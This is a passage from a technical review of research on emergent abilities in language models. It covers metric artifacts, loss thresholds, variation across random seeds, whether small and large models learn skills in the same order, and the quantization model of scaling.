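Schaeffer and colleagues similarly changed the score for GPT-3's arithmetic. They counted how many tokens of the answer would have to change to make it right, and the curves became much smoother. Berti and colleagues object that this count doesn't reflect the size of an error. For example, 2724 is one digit away from the correct sum, 9724, but off by 7,000. They also note that in another of the comparisons, a logarithmic vertical axis makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gentle, and that performance on some tasks, such as modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, still jumps when the score gives partial credit.

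The objection about error size seems weaker than the others. The number of wrong digits is a poor measure of arithmetic skill, but a good measure of how close the model is to an exact match. The formula $p^k$ shows that exact match can jump without a jump in any underlying quantity. It doesn't rule out an underlying jump, so the analyst has to check a continuous score for the task in question.

### Gradual and breakthrough tasks

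Xia and colleagues studied this in OPT using 12 gradual tasks and six breakthrough tasks from BIG-Bench. They chose the tasks by applying two measures from the BIG-Bench project, linearity and breakthroughness, to the scores of the six fully trained models. Both measures divide the total improvement across model sizes by a typical step in score between neighbouring sizes. Linearity uses the root mean square of these steps, which a single large step inflates, while breakthroughness uses the square root of the median squared step, which a single large step hardly affects.

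For example, a task on which six models score 25%, 26%, 25%, 27%, 26% and 60% has a breakthroughness of 35 and a linearity of 2.3. If the scores instead rise by 7 points from each model to the next, both measures are 5. Breakthroughness can also be high just because the small models happen to have nearly equal scores. Xia and colleagues found the two measures insufficient, so they also checked the curves by eye.

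The six breakthrough tasks include matching Swahili proverbs to English ones and choosing a description for a line of code. Average accuracy on these tasks rises steeply once validation perplexity falls below 8. At about the same point, in the 30B and 175B models, the perplexities of the right and wrong options begin to diverge.

On the gradual tasks, the perplexities of right and wrong options fall together at first and separate only near the end of the curve. Accuracy depends on how the options compare, so the shared fall does little to improve it. If training lowers the perplexity of every option from 20 to 12, the model predicts the language of the answers better but is no better at choosing among them. Xia and colleagues therefore attribute the improvement in accuracy to the separation.

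When Xia and colleagues plotted performance on each breakthrough task over the training runs, it improved fairly smoothly instead of jumping. The finished models are far apart in size (175B is almost six times 30B), and the larger model's intermediate checkpoints fill in the gap. A jump across model sizes can therefore appear simply because there are no measurements in between.

However, the single-task curves fluctuate a lot. Xia and colleagues used only tasks with fewer than 1,000 questions. With 150 four-option questions, the standard error near chance is 3.5 percentage points, enough to hide a small sudden step. The closely spaced checkpoints rule out a leap from failure to near-perfect accuracy at one point in training, but not a sudden change in the rate of improvement.

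### A threshold in the loss

Du and colleagues found that on four of their twelve datasets, two examinations and two sets of mathematical word problems, all three model sizes stayed at chance until the training loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. This turning point is why their correlations were weaker for these four. Scores on the other eight rose from the start. Three of the BIG-Bench tasks on which earlier work had reported emergence also showed a turning point.

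They repeated the test on the two examinations with continuous scores. The average probability of the right option stayed flat until the same loss and then rose. The Brier score already improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement does not count. On a four-option test where each letter is right equally often, a model that always gives "A" a probability of 1 has a Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each letter 0.25 has a score of

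$$0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75.$$

On a four-choice question, a model that puts all its probability on a random answer has an average Brier score of 1.5, and a model that gives every answer equal probability scores 0.75. Neither model uses the question. A score can therefore fall from 1.5 to 0.75 just because the model spreads its probability more evenly, so only scores below 0.75 are evidence of ability. In the experiment, the Brier score fell below 0.75 only once the loss had reached the threshold.

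Du and colleagues apply the same argument to four BIG-Bench tasks on which emergence disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score. They suspect that the published scores were divided by the number of answer options. If so, guessing would score 0.25 with two options, 0.1875 with four and 0.16 with five, and only the largest model beats those baselines. The smooth curves would then mostly show models improving while still doing worse than guessing.

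The evidence is strongest for the two examinations. Du and colleagues scored the word problems by exact match after written-out reasoning, and the metric argument predicts a flat start under that score. Even on the examinations, average probability can miss small improvements. A model that gives one letter 97% regardless of the question leaves only 3% for the others, so a slight preference for the right answer would barely change the average. Subtracting each letter's average log-probability before comparing the options would be more sensitive.

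It's also unclear what the models acquire at a loss of 2.2. Learning the format of lettered questions doesn't seem to explain the improvement, since RACE, a reading test with a similar prompt, improved from the start, and the word problems have no options. Du and colleagues suggest that the tasks that improve late are harder, because RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer while MMLU requires knowledge from high school to professional level. They did not test this hypothesis.

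### What the two accounts share

In both studies, models of different sizes reach the turning point at about the same loss. Accuracy also depends on telling right options from wrong ones. The OPT turning point at perplexity 8 is a loss of 2.08, close to the other study's 2.2, but the closeness means little because the models had different training text and tokenisers.

The accounts differ over how abruptly this happens, but part of the disagreement is about words. Xia and colleagues deny a jump. Du and colleagues claim a threshold, which they write as

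$$\text{performance} = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\eta$ is the threshold, 0 stands for chance, and $f$ rises as the loss falls. If $f$ starts from zero, the curve has a corner at $\eta$ but no jump. A steady climb after a flat start satisfies both descriptions.

Du and colleagues hold that performance does not improve before the corner, while Xia and colleagues describe it as improving in step with perplexity throughout training. Neither study can rule out a score that rises very slowly at first and then faster. Such a score would look flat until it beat guessing by more than the noise, about 0.7 points on MMLU. An analyst can measure and report the loss at which the score becomes distinguishable from chance, but that loss will be slightly higher with a larger test set.

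### From a loss threshold to a size threshold

If an ability begins at a certain loss, it will seem to begin at a certain model size whenever all the models train on the same number of tokens. Du and colleagues start from a scaling law for that case:

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters. $L_\infty$ is the loss that an unlimited model would reach with this amount of text. $N_0$ is a fitted constant, the size at which the loss is exactly 1 above $L_\infty$, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the excess shrinks as models grow. The ability is present when $L(N)$ is at or below the threshold $\eta$, so

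$$\left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha} \le \eta - L_\infty .$$

Raising both sides to the power $1/\alpha$ and solving for $N$ gives

$$N \ge N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}.$$

Only models above a certain number of parameters perform better than chance, although nothing special happens to a network at that size.

The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, used earlier to compare the axes, shows how far this size can move. Its exponent is $\alpha = 0.34$, and $N_0$ works out at 47 million parameters. Its $L_\infty$ is 1.69 plus the term for limited text, so it falls as the number of tokens grows. With $\eta = 2.2$:

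| Training tokens | $L_\infty$ | Smallest model that reaches 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 billion | 2.20 | None |
| 100 billion | 2.03 | 8.9 billion parameters |
| 300 billion | 1.94 | 2.5 billion |
| 3 trillion | 1.82 | 0.8 billion |

The sizes are only illustrative because the threshold and the formula come from different training text, but the pattern explains why published size thresholds become outdated. Du and colleagues give the example of LLaMA-13B, which beat the 175B GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more text with better filtering.

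The derived size is also very sensitive to the threshold. At 300 billion tokens, lowering $\eta$ to 2.15 increases the required size from 2.5 to 4.7 billion parameters, and raising it to 2.25 reduces the size to 1.5 billion. Reading $\eta$ off a graph to within 0.05 therefore determines the size only to within a factor of about three.

Memorising facts may also require a minimum model size. Berti and colleagues describe work by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large body of web text. Below a certain model size, or a certain share of biographies, the models memorised almost none of the facts, even after thousands of repetitions. The validation loss also changed sharply at the threshold. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. In their account, training devotes parameters to whatever text lowers the loss most, and the biographies receive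 some only when improving further on web text would lower the loss by a small enough amount. The frequency at which a fact must appear to be memorised is then proportional to $1/N^{\alpha+1}$, where $N$ is the model size. With $\alpha = 0.34$, doubling the model size would reduce the required frequency by a factor of 2.5.

A loss threshold also applies only to a given mixture of training text. Berti and colleagues cite an experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025), who continued training Llama 2 7B on Basque, with or without 20% English text. The two versions had almost the same perplexity on Basque, but the one with English gained eight points on Basque multiple-choice tests between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other never made a similar gain. The version without English had lost most of its ability to use examples in the prompt, and this loss did not show up in its Basque perplexity.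 Du and colleagues claim a common threshold only for a fixed corpus, so the experiment is consistent with their claim, but it shows that their threshold of 2.2 cannot be applied to models trained on other text.

### A controlled test with small networks

Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested the loss threshold in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, using an artificial task where the score is continuous and the best possible predictions are known. Each sequence begins with a random list of five numbers, which is then rotated or reflected in the same way at every step. The training examples interleave pieces of several sequences, with a label before and after each piece. When a label returns, the network has to resume that label's sequence. The labels change from one example to the next, so the network can't memorise them.

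Just after a label returns, the network can identify the sequence only by that label. For later predictions, it can also use the numbers it has just seen. Daniels and colleagues measured both abilities by squared error. In their 2.42-million-parameter network, the ability to continue the first sequence in an example improved gradually. Recall from the label alone did not improve until about 15 million training examples when there was one earlier sequence to recall, and about 25 million when there were five. Then the error fell steeply. Since they used the same measure for both abilities, the measure can't explain why one improved gradually and the other abruptly.

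They then compared four networks with between 212,000 and 10.7 million parameters. The larger ones acquired recall after fewer examples, but when plotted against held-out loss the curves came together. In one comparison, recall from the label began at a loss of about 0.065 in all four. Using the numbers after the label began earlier, at slightly above 0.1. (These losses are squared errors and have nothing to do with the 2.2 of Du and colleagues.)

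The smallest network was an exception in another comparison. It began to recall from the label at a loss about 0.02 higher than the other three did, which is a large gap relative to a threshold of 0.065. Size is only one possible reason, because the smallest network also trained with about ten times the learning rate of the 2.42-million-parameter one and four times its batch size, and it had three layers instead of 12. The experiment supports a common threshold as a good approximation, but its design can't show why the smallest network differed.

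Daniels and colleagues also found some evidence of the same split in OLMo 2 7B. They gave its checkpoints two example translations between Spanish and English, labeled "X:" and "Y:" instead of with the names of the languages. Accuracy on the first token of the translation rose sharply around step 50,000, or roughly 200 billion tokens. Accuracy on the second token was higher and rose more gradually. The gap between the two disappeared when the labels named the languages. The model could already translate before step 50,000, but it could not reliably infer from the examples that it should. An analyst who scored only complete translations would have mistaken the point when the model learned to infer the task for the point when it learned to translate.

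### Abilities that appear in only some runs

All these thresholds are reliable only if another run of the same size would give the same result. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small networks at each of several sizes to add numbers, changing only the random seed. The networks trained on sums with up to 35 digits and were tested on sums with 40. At many sizes, the runs either mostly succeeded on the longer sums or mostly failed, with few in between.

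Zhao and colleagues found that as the networks grew, the most common score jumped from low to high. But the share of successful runs, which they defined as those above 20% accuracy, increased gradually, and so did the average accuracy of those runs. A researcher who trains one network per size sees only one score from the distribution at each size. The curve jumps if these scores switch from the low group to the high group, and it looks smooth if they stay in one group. Zhao and colleagues found seeds that produced each kind of curve.

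The runs still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous score, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, so exact match had not created the groups. The change between two and three layers was abrupt, though. Networks with two layers essentially never succeeded, while some with three layers did. Zhao and colleagues call this point the minimum capacity, and it is well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

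Fully pretraining a large model 200 times is infeasible, so for MMLU they instead took Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random parameters, and continued training it on news text mixed with MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored close to zero. At 10%, some runs still scored close to zero, while others scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 runs reached about that score. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B reached it consistently with only 10% MMLU questions. Across runs, the losses on MMLU answers also fell into separate groups, whereas the distribution of general training loss had a single peak.

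Chance on MMLU is 25%, so a score near zero means the model failed to give valid answers. Many of the "successful" runs had learned little more than to reply with a letter. The experiment is good evidence that learning an answer format can depend on the seed, but weak evidence that learning knowledge or reasoning does. Repairing a damaged model may also vary more across seeds than ordinary pretraining does.

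When some runs at a given size succeed and others fail, the threshold size a researcher finds depends partly on chance. Suppose 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% of runs succeed at four increasing sizes, and a researcher trains one model of each size. There is a 10% chance that the smallest successful model is the first size, a 27% chance that it is the second, a 38% chance that it is the third and a 23% chance that it is the fourth. In the other 2.5% of cases, no model succeeds. In about a quarter of cases, a model fails even though a smaller one succeeded.

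Researchers should then report two sizes instead of a single threshold, the smallest size at which any run succeeds and the size at which half of the runs do. Establishing the smallest size takes many runs. If 10% of runs succeed at a given size, there is a 35% chance that ten runs will all fail, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. The earlier rule for choosing the number of seeds does not help here because it assumes that scores are scattered around one average.

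Loss thresholds have the same problem, since runs with similar training loss could fall into different groups. It is some reassurance that all three of Du and colleagues' large models took off near a loss of 2.2. If only half of all runs did so, the chance of this result would have been one in eight. This is far from proof, and a success rate of 80% would be quite compatible with the result.

### Induction heads

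The best-known claim of an abrupt change during pretraining concerns induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "Mary Smith" occurs early in a text and "Mary" occurs again, an induction head raises the probability of "Smith". Olsson and colleagues linked the formation of induction heads to a phase change in which models acquire in-context learning (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). Xia and colleagues cite this finding but saw no phase change in anything they measured in OPT.

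The two results hardly conflict, because in-context learning starts at about 2.5 billion tokens and few OPT checkpoints fall near that point. The three largest models have none that early. The 1.3B model has checkpoints at 2 and 6 billion tokens, and the 6.7B model's first is at 4 billion. Only the 125M model has several in this period, at 1, 3, 5 and 7 billion.

The measurements also differ because Olsson and colleagues followed one type of component, whereas average accuracy on 74 tasks depends on many components that may form at different times. A sudden change in one component could raise the average only slightly. Pythia would allow a fairer comparison across sizes, but even its checkpoints in this period are at 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 billion tokens, so models of two sizes could form induction heads a billion tokens apart and still first show them at the same checkpoint.

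## Comparing the order in which small and large models learn

Once every task has an emergence time, an analyst can sort the tasks by those times for each model and compare the orders.

### Rank correlation

The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$. It replaces the emergence times with ranks, so that the first task to emerge has rank 1. If there are $n$ tasks and the two models' ranks for task $i$ differ by $d_i$,

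$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The result is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed orders. In the invented example below, times are in billions of tokens.

| Task | Small model | Rank | Large model | Rank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 20 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Uppercase | 40 | 2 | 40 | 3 | −1 |
| Plurals | 100 | 3 | 30 | 2 | 1 |
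| Translation | 180 | 4 | 90 | 4 | 0 |
| Two-step arithmetic | never | 5 | 250 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. Five tasks can be ordered in 120 ways, and only five of those agree at least this well with the small model's order, so a random order would do so about 4% of the time.

The small model never learned arithmetic, so that task is ranked last by convention. If it had never learned translation either, the two tasks would share rank 4.5, and $\rho$ (now calculated as the ordinary correlation between the ranks) would be 0.87. $\rho$ does not measure learning speed, so it would still be 0.9 if the large model had learned every task ten times sooner.

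Researchers first compared learning orders on grammar and other linguistic skills. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) correlated the scores of four small GPT-2 models that differed in their initial parameters. The correlation was already high after 10,000 steps, when the models were still poor at predicting text. *Language acquisition* (2023) describes a significance test for whether 48 models share a learning order. The test averages the rank correlations over all pairs of models, then shuffles the ranks and recalculates the average 1,000 times. The order counts as shared if the original average exceeds every shuffled one.

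### One order across four model families

Liu and colleagues applied rank correlation to a much wider range of skills. Their 53 simple tasks include copying a string, forming plurals, translating words, naming capitals and doing small sums. Their 38 composite tasks chain such operations. The models come from the OLMo 2, OLMo 3, LLM360 and Pythia families and have between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. They count a skill as having emerged when a model reaches 80% accuracy on it.

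Across the 45 pairs of ten models, the correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. The ten models are the nine used in the rest of the study plus Pythia-2.8B. The models learned copying and simple pronoun questions first, then changes of case, then changes of word form, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. They learned harder and composite tasks last.

The individual pairs suggest that size affects the order more than the training text does.

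| Pair | Main difference | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 2 13B | Size, about 2 times | 0.93 |
| OLMo 2 7B and Crystal 7B | Text | 0.92 |
| OLMo 2 1B and Pythia-1.4B | Text | 0.92 |
| Pythia-410M and Pythia-12B | Size, about 30 times | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 2 13B | Size, 13 times | 0.72 |
| Pythia-410M and OLMo 2 13B | Size, about 30 times, and text | 0.64 |

The order in which OLMo 2 1B learns is closer to that of a Pythia model of about the same size than to that of the 13B model from its own family. So the order is broadly similar across models, but a small model's order predicts that of a model twice its size better than that of one ten times its size.

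Liu and colleagues also checked whether composite tasks emerge after their parts. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite emerged no earlier than either part. It emerged before one part in 19 cases, which they call weak inversions, and before both parts in three cases, which they call strong inversions. They list only 38 composites and don't explain the total of 76. If a composite and its two parts emerged in random order, without ties, the composite would come last in about 25 of the 76 cases and first in about another 25, so three strong inversions is far fewer than expected by chance.

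The count of 54 is generous, though, because a composite that never emerges also counts as in order. Twelve of the 38 composites end by reversing a word, and models usually scored zero on these throughout training. If these composites make up the same share of the 76 cases, they account for 24 of the 54, and only 30 of the other 52 cases (58%) are in order.

All three strong inversions involve finding a first letter. The simple version of that task uses whole sentences, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composites use single words, so the simple version may be harder than the composites. Even if models learned every composite after its parts, this would not prove that they build composites out of those parts. A composite requires at least as much as each part does, so a model would tend to learn it later even from scratch.

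### Fixed and relative thresholds

An absolute threshold is the same accuracy for every model. A relative threshold is a fraction of the model's own best score on the task. The agreement between models depends heavily on which one the analyst chooses. These are Liu and colleagues' results for the 36 pairs among nine models:

| Definition of emergence | Mean $\rho$ | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
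| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Half of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Suppose a weak model peaks at 10% on a 20-question task. It reaches half its best score with one right answer, which may be luck at the first checkpoint. A strong model that peaks at 90% must reach 45%. The weak model's time to half its best score is almost no evidence of ability, but the ranking treats it the same as the strong model's. Liu and colleagues give this explanation and suggest that models share the order in which computations start to work, and that a fixed threshold captures this order better.

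Their claim that the agreement holds only under absolute thresholds is a little too strong. Among the three Pythia models, correlations were still 0.75 to 0.87 when the threshold was half of the best score, compared with 0.82 to 0.91 at 50% accuracy. At 80% of the best score, they fell to between 0.52 and 0.72. The drop is largest between model families. For Pythia-1.4B and OLMo 2 13B, changing the threshold from 50% accuracy to half of the best score cut the correlation from 0.72 to 0.09.

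### Ties among tasks that neither model learns

Ties may also explain part of the drop. Suppose two models learn the same five tasks out of ten, in unrelated orders, and neither learns the other five. The unlearned tasks tie at rank 8 in both models, and $\rho$ is 0.86. It is this high because the models learn the same tasks, not because they learn them in a similar order.

With many tasks, if a share $u$ of them goes unlearned in both models and the order of the rest is unrelated,

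$$\rho \approx \frac{3u}{3u+(1-u)^2}.$$

The formula gives 0.34 for $u = 13\%$, 0.65 for 30% and 0.86 for 50%. The twelve reversal composites alone make up 13% of the 91 tasks. Relative thresholds break most of these ties, because any model with a nonzero best score reaches a given fraction of that score. Ties could also produce some of the size effect in the table of pairs, because models of similar size tend to fail on the same tasks.

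Ties probably do not explain all of the agreement. More tasks pass 50% than 80%, so fewer are tied at the lower threshold, yet agreement is higher there. This comparison is imperfect because the 80% figure also requires three checkpoints in a row. A correlation over only the tasks that both models learned would settle whether ties account for the agreement.

Short tests can inflate the agreement too. Three of the logic tasks have only 12 questions each, with two possible answers per question. If the two answers are equally common, a model that guesses will score above 50% at 39% of checkpoints, so every model will nearly always seem to learn the task within the first few checkpoints, even if it is only guessing. Scoring above 80% takes ten right answers, and a guessing model has about a one in three chance of doing that at least once in 20 checkpoints.

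### Predicting one curve from others

Liu and colleagues also tested whether tasks that a model represents in similar ways have similar learning curves. For each task, they collected prompts that the model answered correctly and averaged its internal state at the last position, just before the answer. The average is called a function vector. They then hid the curve of one composite task and predicted its score at each point $t$ in training from the scores of the other tasks:

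$$\hat a(t) = k^{\top}(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y_t.$$

Here $y_t$ contains the other tasks' scores at $t$, $k$ contains their similarities to the hidden task, and $K$ contains their similarities to one another. $I$ is the identity matrix, and the small constant $\lambda$ keeps the prediction from relying too heavily on any one task. In effect, the prediction is a weighted sum of the other tasks' curves.

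The mean $R^2$ over 26 composite tasks was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model, and the average error was between 7 and 20 percentage points. In OLMo 2 7B, the method predicted the curve for translating French into capitalised English with an $R^2$ of 0.99, compared with 0.51 for translating English into capitalised French.

These $R^2$ values are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem, because they are squared correlations, and a prediction that is half the true score at every point still gets 1. Any two curves that mostly rise also tend to correlate, whatever makes them rise. For example, a score that rises steadily through the whole run and one that rises steadily until halfway and then stays flat have an $R^2$ of 0.80. When Liu and colleagues used only simple tasks for the prediction, $R^2$ rose for two of the nine models, but the average error grew to between 19 and 32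 points. They infer that composites share something their parts lack, but the error may have grown only because composites are harder, which would make predictions from simple tasks too high.

The method also can't be used as a forecast, because it requires a model that can already answer some of the hidden task's questions, as well as the other tasks' curves from the same run. The set also includes closely related tasks, such as writing plurals and "-ing" forms in capitals, and leaves out the composite tasks on which models scored near zero throughout.

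### From word frequency to longer contexts

Models also go through stages in how they predict ordinary text. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared model predictions with n-gram probabilities, which come from counting word sequences. A 1-gram probability is how common a word is. A 2-gram probability also uses the word before it, so "bank" becomes much more likely after "river", and a 5-gram probability uses the previous four words.

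Michaelov and colleagues tested 1,418 checkpoints on more than 110,000 words in sentences that were not in the training data. The models had 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Most of the designs were transformers, like GPT and Pythia, but the researchers also trained small Mamba and RWKV models, which do not use a transformer's attention. In every model, predictions first came to resemble 1-gram probabilities, then 2-gram, and so on up to 5-gram.

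Michaelov and colleagues then predicted each model's log-probabilities from a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the context. They describe three phases:

1. The influence of word frequency rises sharply. At its peak, the three predictors explain 86% to 98% of the variation in the model's predictions.
2. Frequency loses influence and the 5-gram probability gains it.
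3. The changes slow down and the influences settle.

All sizes went through these phases, but larger models moved further away from word frequency and towards longer contexts. By the end of training, the three predictors explained less of the variation for the largest models than for the small ones, but still at least half. This fits the OPT results, where the curves for single tokens mostly overlapped across sizes but the larger models went further.

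The timing of the phases was less regular than their order. Larger Pythia models generally entered the phases earlier, but the smaller of two GPT-2 models trained on other text entered them before the larger one. Those GPT-2 models and the newly trained models entered the phases in fewer steps than Pythia, even though they used about 0.5 million tokens per step and Pythia used 2 million. They therefore needed less than a quarter as much text, so models that go through the phases in the same order don't necessarily reach them after the same number of tokens. The Mamba and RWKV models were trained on only about 2 billion tokens each, so the evidence that architecture makes no difference covers only early training.

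Models of different sizes within one suite can learn on more similar schedules. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that task abilities, and the network components behind them, emerged at similar token counts. Nishida and colleagues report that, across six Pythia sizes, the influence of training examples changed in broadly the same pattern, but at different times and with different strength.

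### Shortcuts before facts

A shared order is less useful if the small model stops partway through it. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* gives a clear example. Asked whether France or Brazil has the larger area, a model can name the country that appears more often in its training data (France), the one in a particular position in the question, or the one that is larger (Brazil).

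At each checkpoint, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts the model's choices from how often each country had occurred in the training text so far, its position in the question, and the two countries' areas. They then removed one predictor at a time. A larger fall in the regression's accuracy meant that the model's choices depended more on the removed predictor.

All four OLMo 2 models first favoured the more frequent name and then favoured a position. The 1B and 7B models stayed at that second stage. The 13B model began to answer from the areas after about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32B model after about 400 billion.

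Both successful models had used about $7.7 \times 10^{22}$ operations at that point, by the $6ND$ estimate. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues also gives them nearly the same loss, 2.02 and 2.03, as a common loss threshold would require. The 7B model is harder to explain, because the same formula predicts that it would reach 2.02 after about 2 trillion tokens, halfway through its main training stage, yet it still hadn't learned the task by the end of that stage. The real losses could differ from the formula's estimates by more than these small gaps, so someone would need to measure them on the checkpoints before treating the 7B model as an exception to the threshold.

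The researchers tested the 32B model on nine comparisons, including countries' populations and people's birth years. Each comparison had two versions, one asking for the larger item and one for the smaller. At the first available checkpoint, after 9 billion tokens, name frequency was the main influence on the model's answers in 15 of the 18 versions. Eight of those 15 asked for the smaller item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong, so the influence of frequency did not reflect partial knowledge. The model skipped a stage in some versions and did not learn all 18, but the stages that appeared mostly kept the same order.

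The researchers also tested what causes these stages by training 163M-parameter models on natural text mixed with sentences that state the right answer. With none of these sentences, or with 0.01%, the models stayed at the position stage. With 0.1%, they went through all three stages, and with 1% they went straight from the frequency stage to the right answer. When the researchers selected text in which all the countries were about equally common, the frequency stage became much weaker and the models learned the task sooner. This selection also changed the text's topics, which may account for some of the effect.

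More relevant text can therefore have the same effect on a small model as more parameters have on a large one. So if a small model doesn't show a stage, that is only weak evidence that the stage doesn't exist. Someone with only the 1B and 7B curves would have concluded that pretraining ends in a position bias.

### Discrete skills and a smooth loss

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* proposes an explanation for why models of different sizes would learn in the same order. It treats a model's knowledge as a set of separate skills, or quanta, each of which the model either has or lacks. Some skills help predict many more tokens than others, and learning these lowers the loss most, so models learn them first. Larger models follow the same order but learn more of the skills.

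The model assumes that the usefulness of the skills follows a power law. The share of tokens that need skill number $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)},$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose the loss on those tokens is $b$ before the model learns the skill and $a$ afterwards. A model that has learned the first $n$ skills then has an average loss of

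$$L_n = \sum_{k=1}^{n} a\,p_k + \sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} b\,p_k = a + (b-a)\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k.$$

Only the unlearned skills contribute to the last sum. Replacing it with an integral gives

$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

If each skill takes up $C$ parameters, a model with $N$ parameters has room for $N/C$ of them, and its loss above the floor $a$ falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. The model learns each skill in a single step, but the total loss looks smooth. For Pythia, the measured exponent is 0.083, so halving the loss above $a$ would take about 4,200 times as many skills.

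The theory works well on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, each of which is to determine whether a certain set of three bits contains an odd number of ones. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for more common subtasks, and the average loss followed a power law. There is little evidence that the theory holds for real text. The researchers grouped 10,000 tokens by how the smallest Pythia model would adjust its parameters to predict them, and treated each group as a skill. Group size fell with rank at a slope of −1.24. The theory predicts −1.08, and the uncertainty is at least 0.2. According to the paper, its riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

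The model explains the shared learning order better than the timing. It treats parameters and text as separate limits, so it predicts that a small model with room for a skill will learn it after the same amount of text as a large one. In the country comparison, the 13B and 32B models both learned the task, but the 13B model needed two and a half times as much text. The paper acknowledges that larger networks learn more efficiently in practice.

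### Skills that depend on one another

The simple version of the theory also treats skills as independent. The composite tasks suggest that they are not, as does the fact that models rarely learn a composite before both of its parts. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* acknowledges that a network of dependencies might be more realistic. The two accounts are hard to tell apart because a composite is usually rarer in text than its parts, so frequency also predicts that models learn the parts first. Composites that occur more often than one of their parts would help distinguish the accounts.

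Independent skills can also interact through the training algorithm. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a small network on two unrelated tasks, one of which occurred ten times as often as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times expected from its frequency, and rapid progress on it began just as the network finished learning the more common one.

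They explain this by the way common training algorithms rescale the gradient, which makes the parameters move by about the same amount however small the gradient is. Until the network learns the frequent task, that task largely determines the direction of the movement. Afterward, the rare task determines the direction and gets almost the full step. In the extreme case, the network learns skills one after another, like falling dominoes, and the time to reach skill $n$ grows in proportion to $n$, rather than as $n^{\alpha+1}$ as in the quantization model. In that case, frequency determines the order in which skills emerge but not the spacing between them, which would make the order more stable across models than the emergence times.

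### Errors that start early and stay

An early skill can also interfere with a later one. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained one OPT model on 100 million words and tested it during training on BLiMP, a grammar test with 67 classes of 1,000 sentence pairs each. Each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. They compared the model's perplexities on the two kinds of sentence in the first 30% and the last 30% of checkpoints.

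| Early preference | Late preference | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | Grammatical | 34 |
| Ungrammatical | Grammatical | 9 |
| Ungrammatical | Ungrammatical | 24 |
| Grammatical | Ungrammatical | 0 |

Manna and colleagues' explanation is that the model goes through a stage in which it mostly tracks pairs of neighbouring words, much as Michaelov and colleagues found. "About" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does, so a model that relies on neighbouring words will prefer the ungrammatical "Patrick is about to talk to" to the grammatical "Patrick is irritating to talk to". They suggest that the model then builds on this preference, and that the evidence against it is too weak and comes too late to undo it.

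The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Manna and colleagues judged by hand whether word pairs favoured the wrong sentence, already knowing the outcome for each class. They considered 14 of the 24 persistent errors suitable for the test, and 12 of those fitted the explanation. The other ten either showed hardly any preference or compared sentences that differ in irrelevant ways. One of the 24 had disappeared by the last few checkpoints. So this single small run probably had closer to 14 serious persistent errors than 24.

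More text does not remove all of them. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) trained a 124M GPT-2 model on 10 billion tokens, and two of the same classes stayed far below chance. Accuracy on one, which tests reflexive pronouns such as "himself", improved early in training and then gradually declined. The low score on the other may be partly due to the test itself, because Manna and colleagues found its grammatical sentences very strange in meaning.

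The quantization model doesn't allow for such errors, because each new skill in it can only help. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, they can occur when a network has fewer dimensions than there are skills to learn. Some skills then conflict with more frequent ones, and the network never learns them or ends up worse than guessing. If that is the cause, small models should get stuck more often than large ones, which would also fit small models' continued reliance on word frequency.

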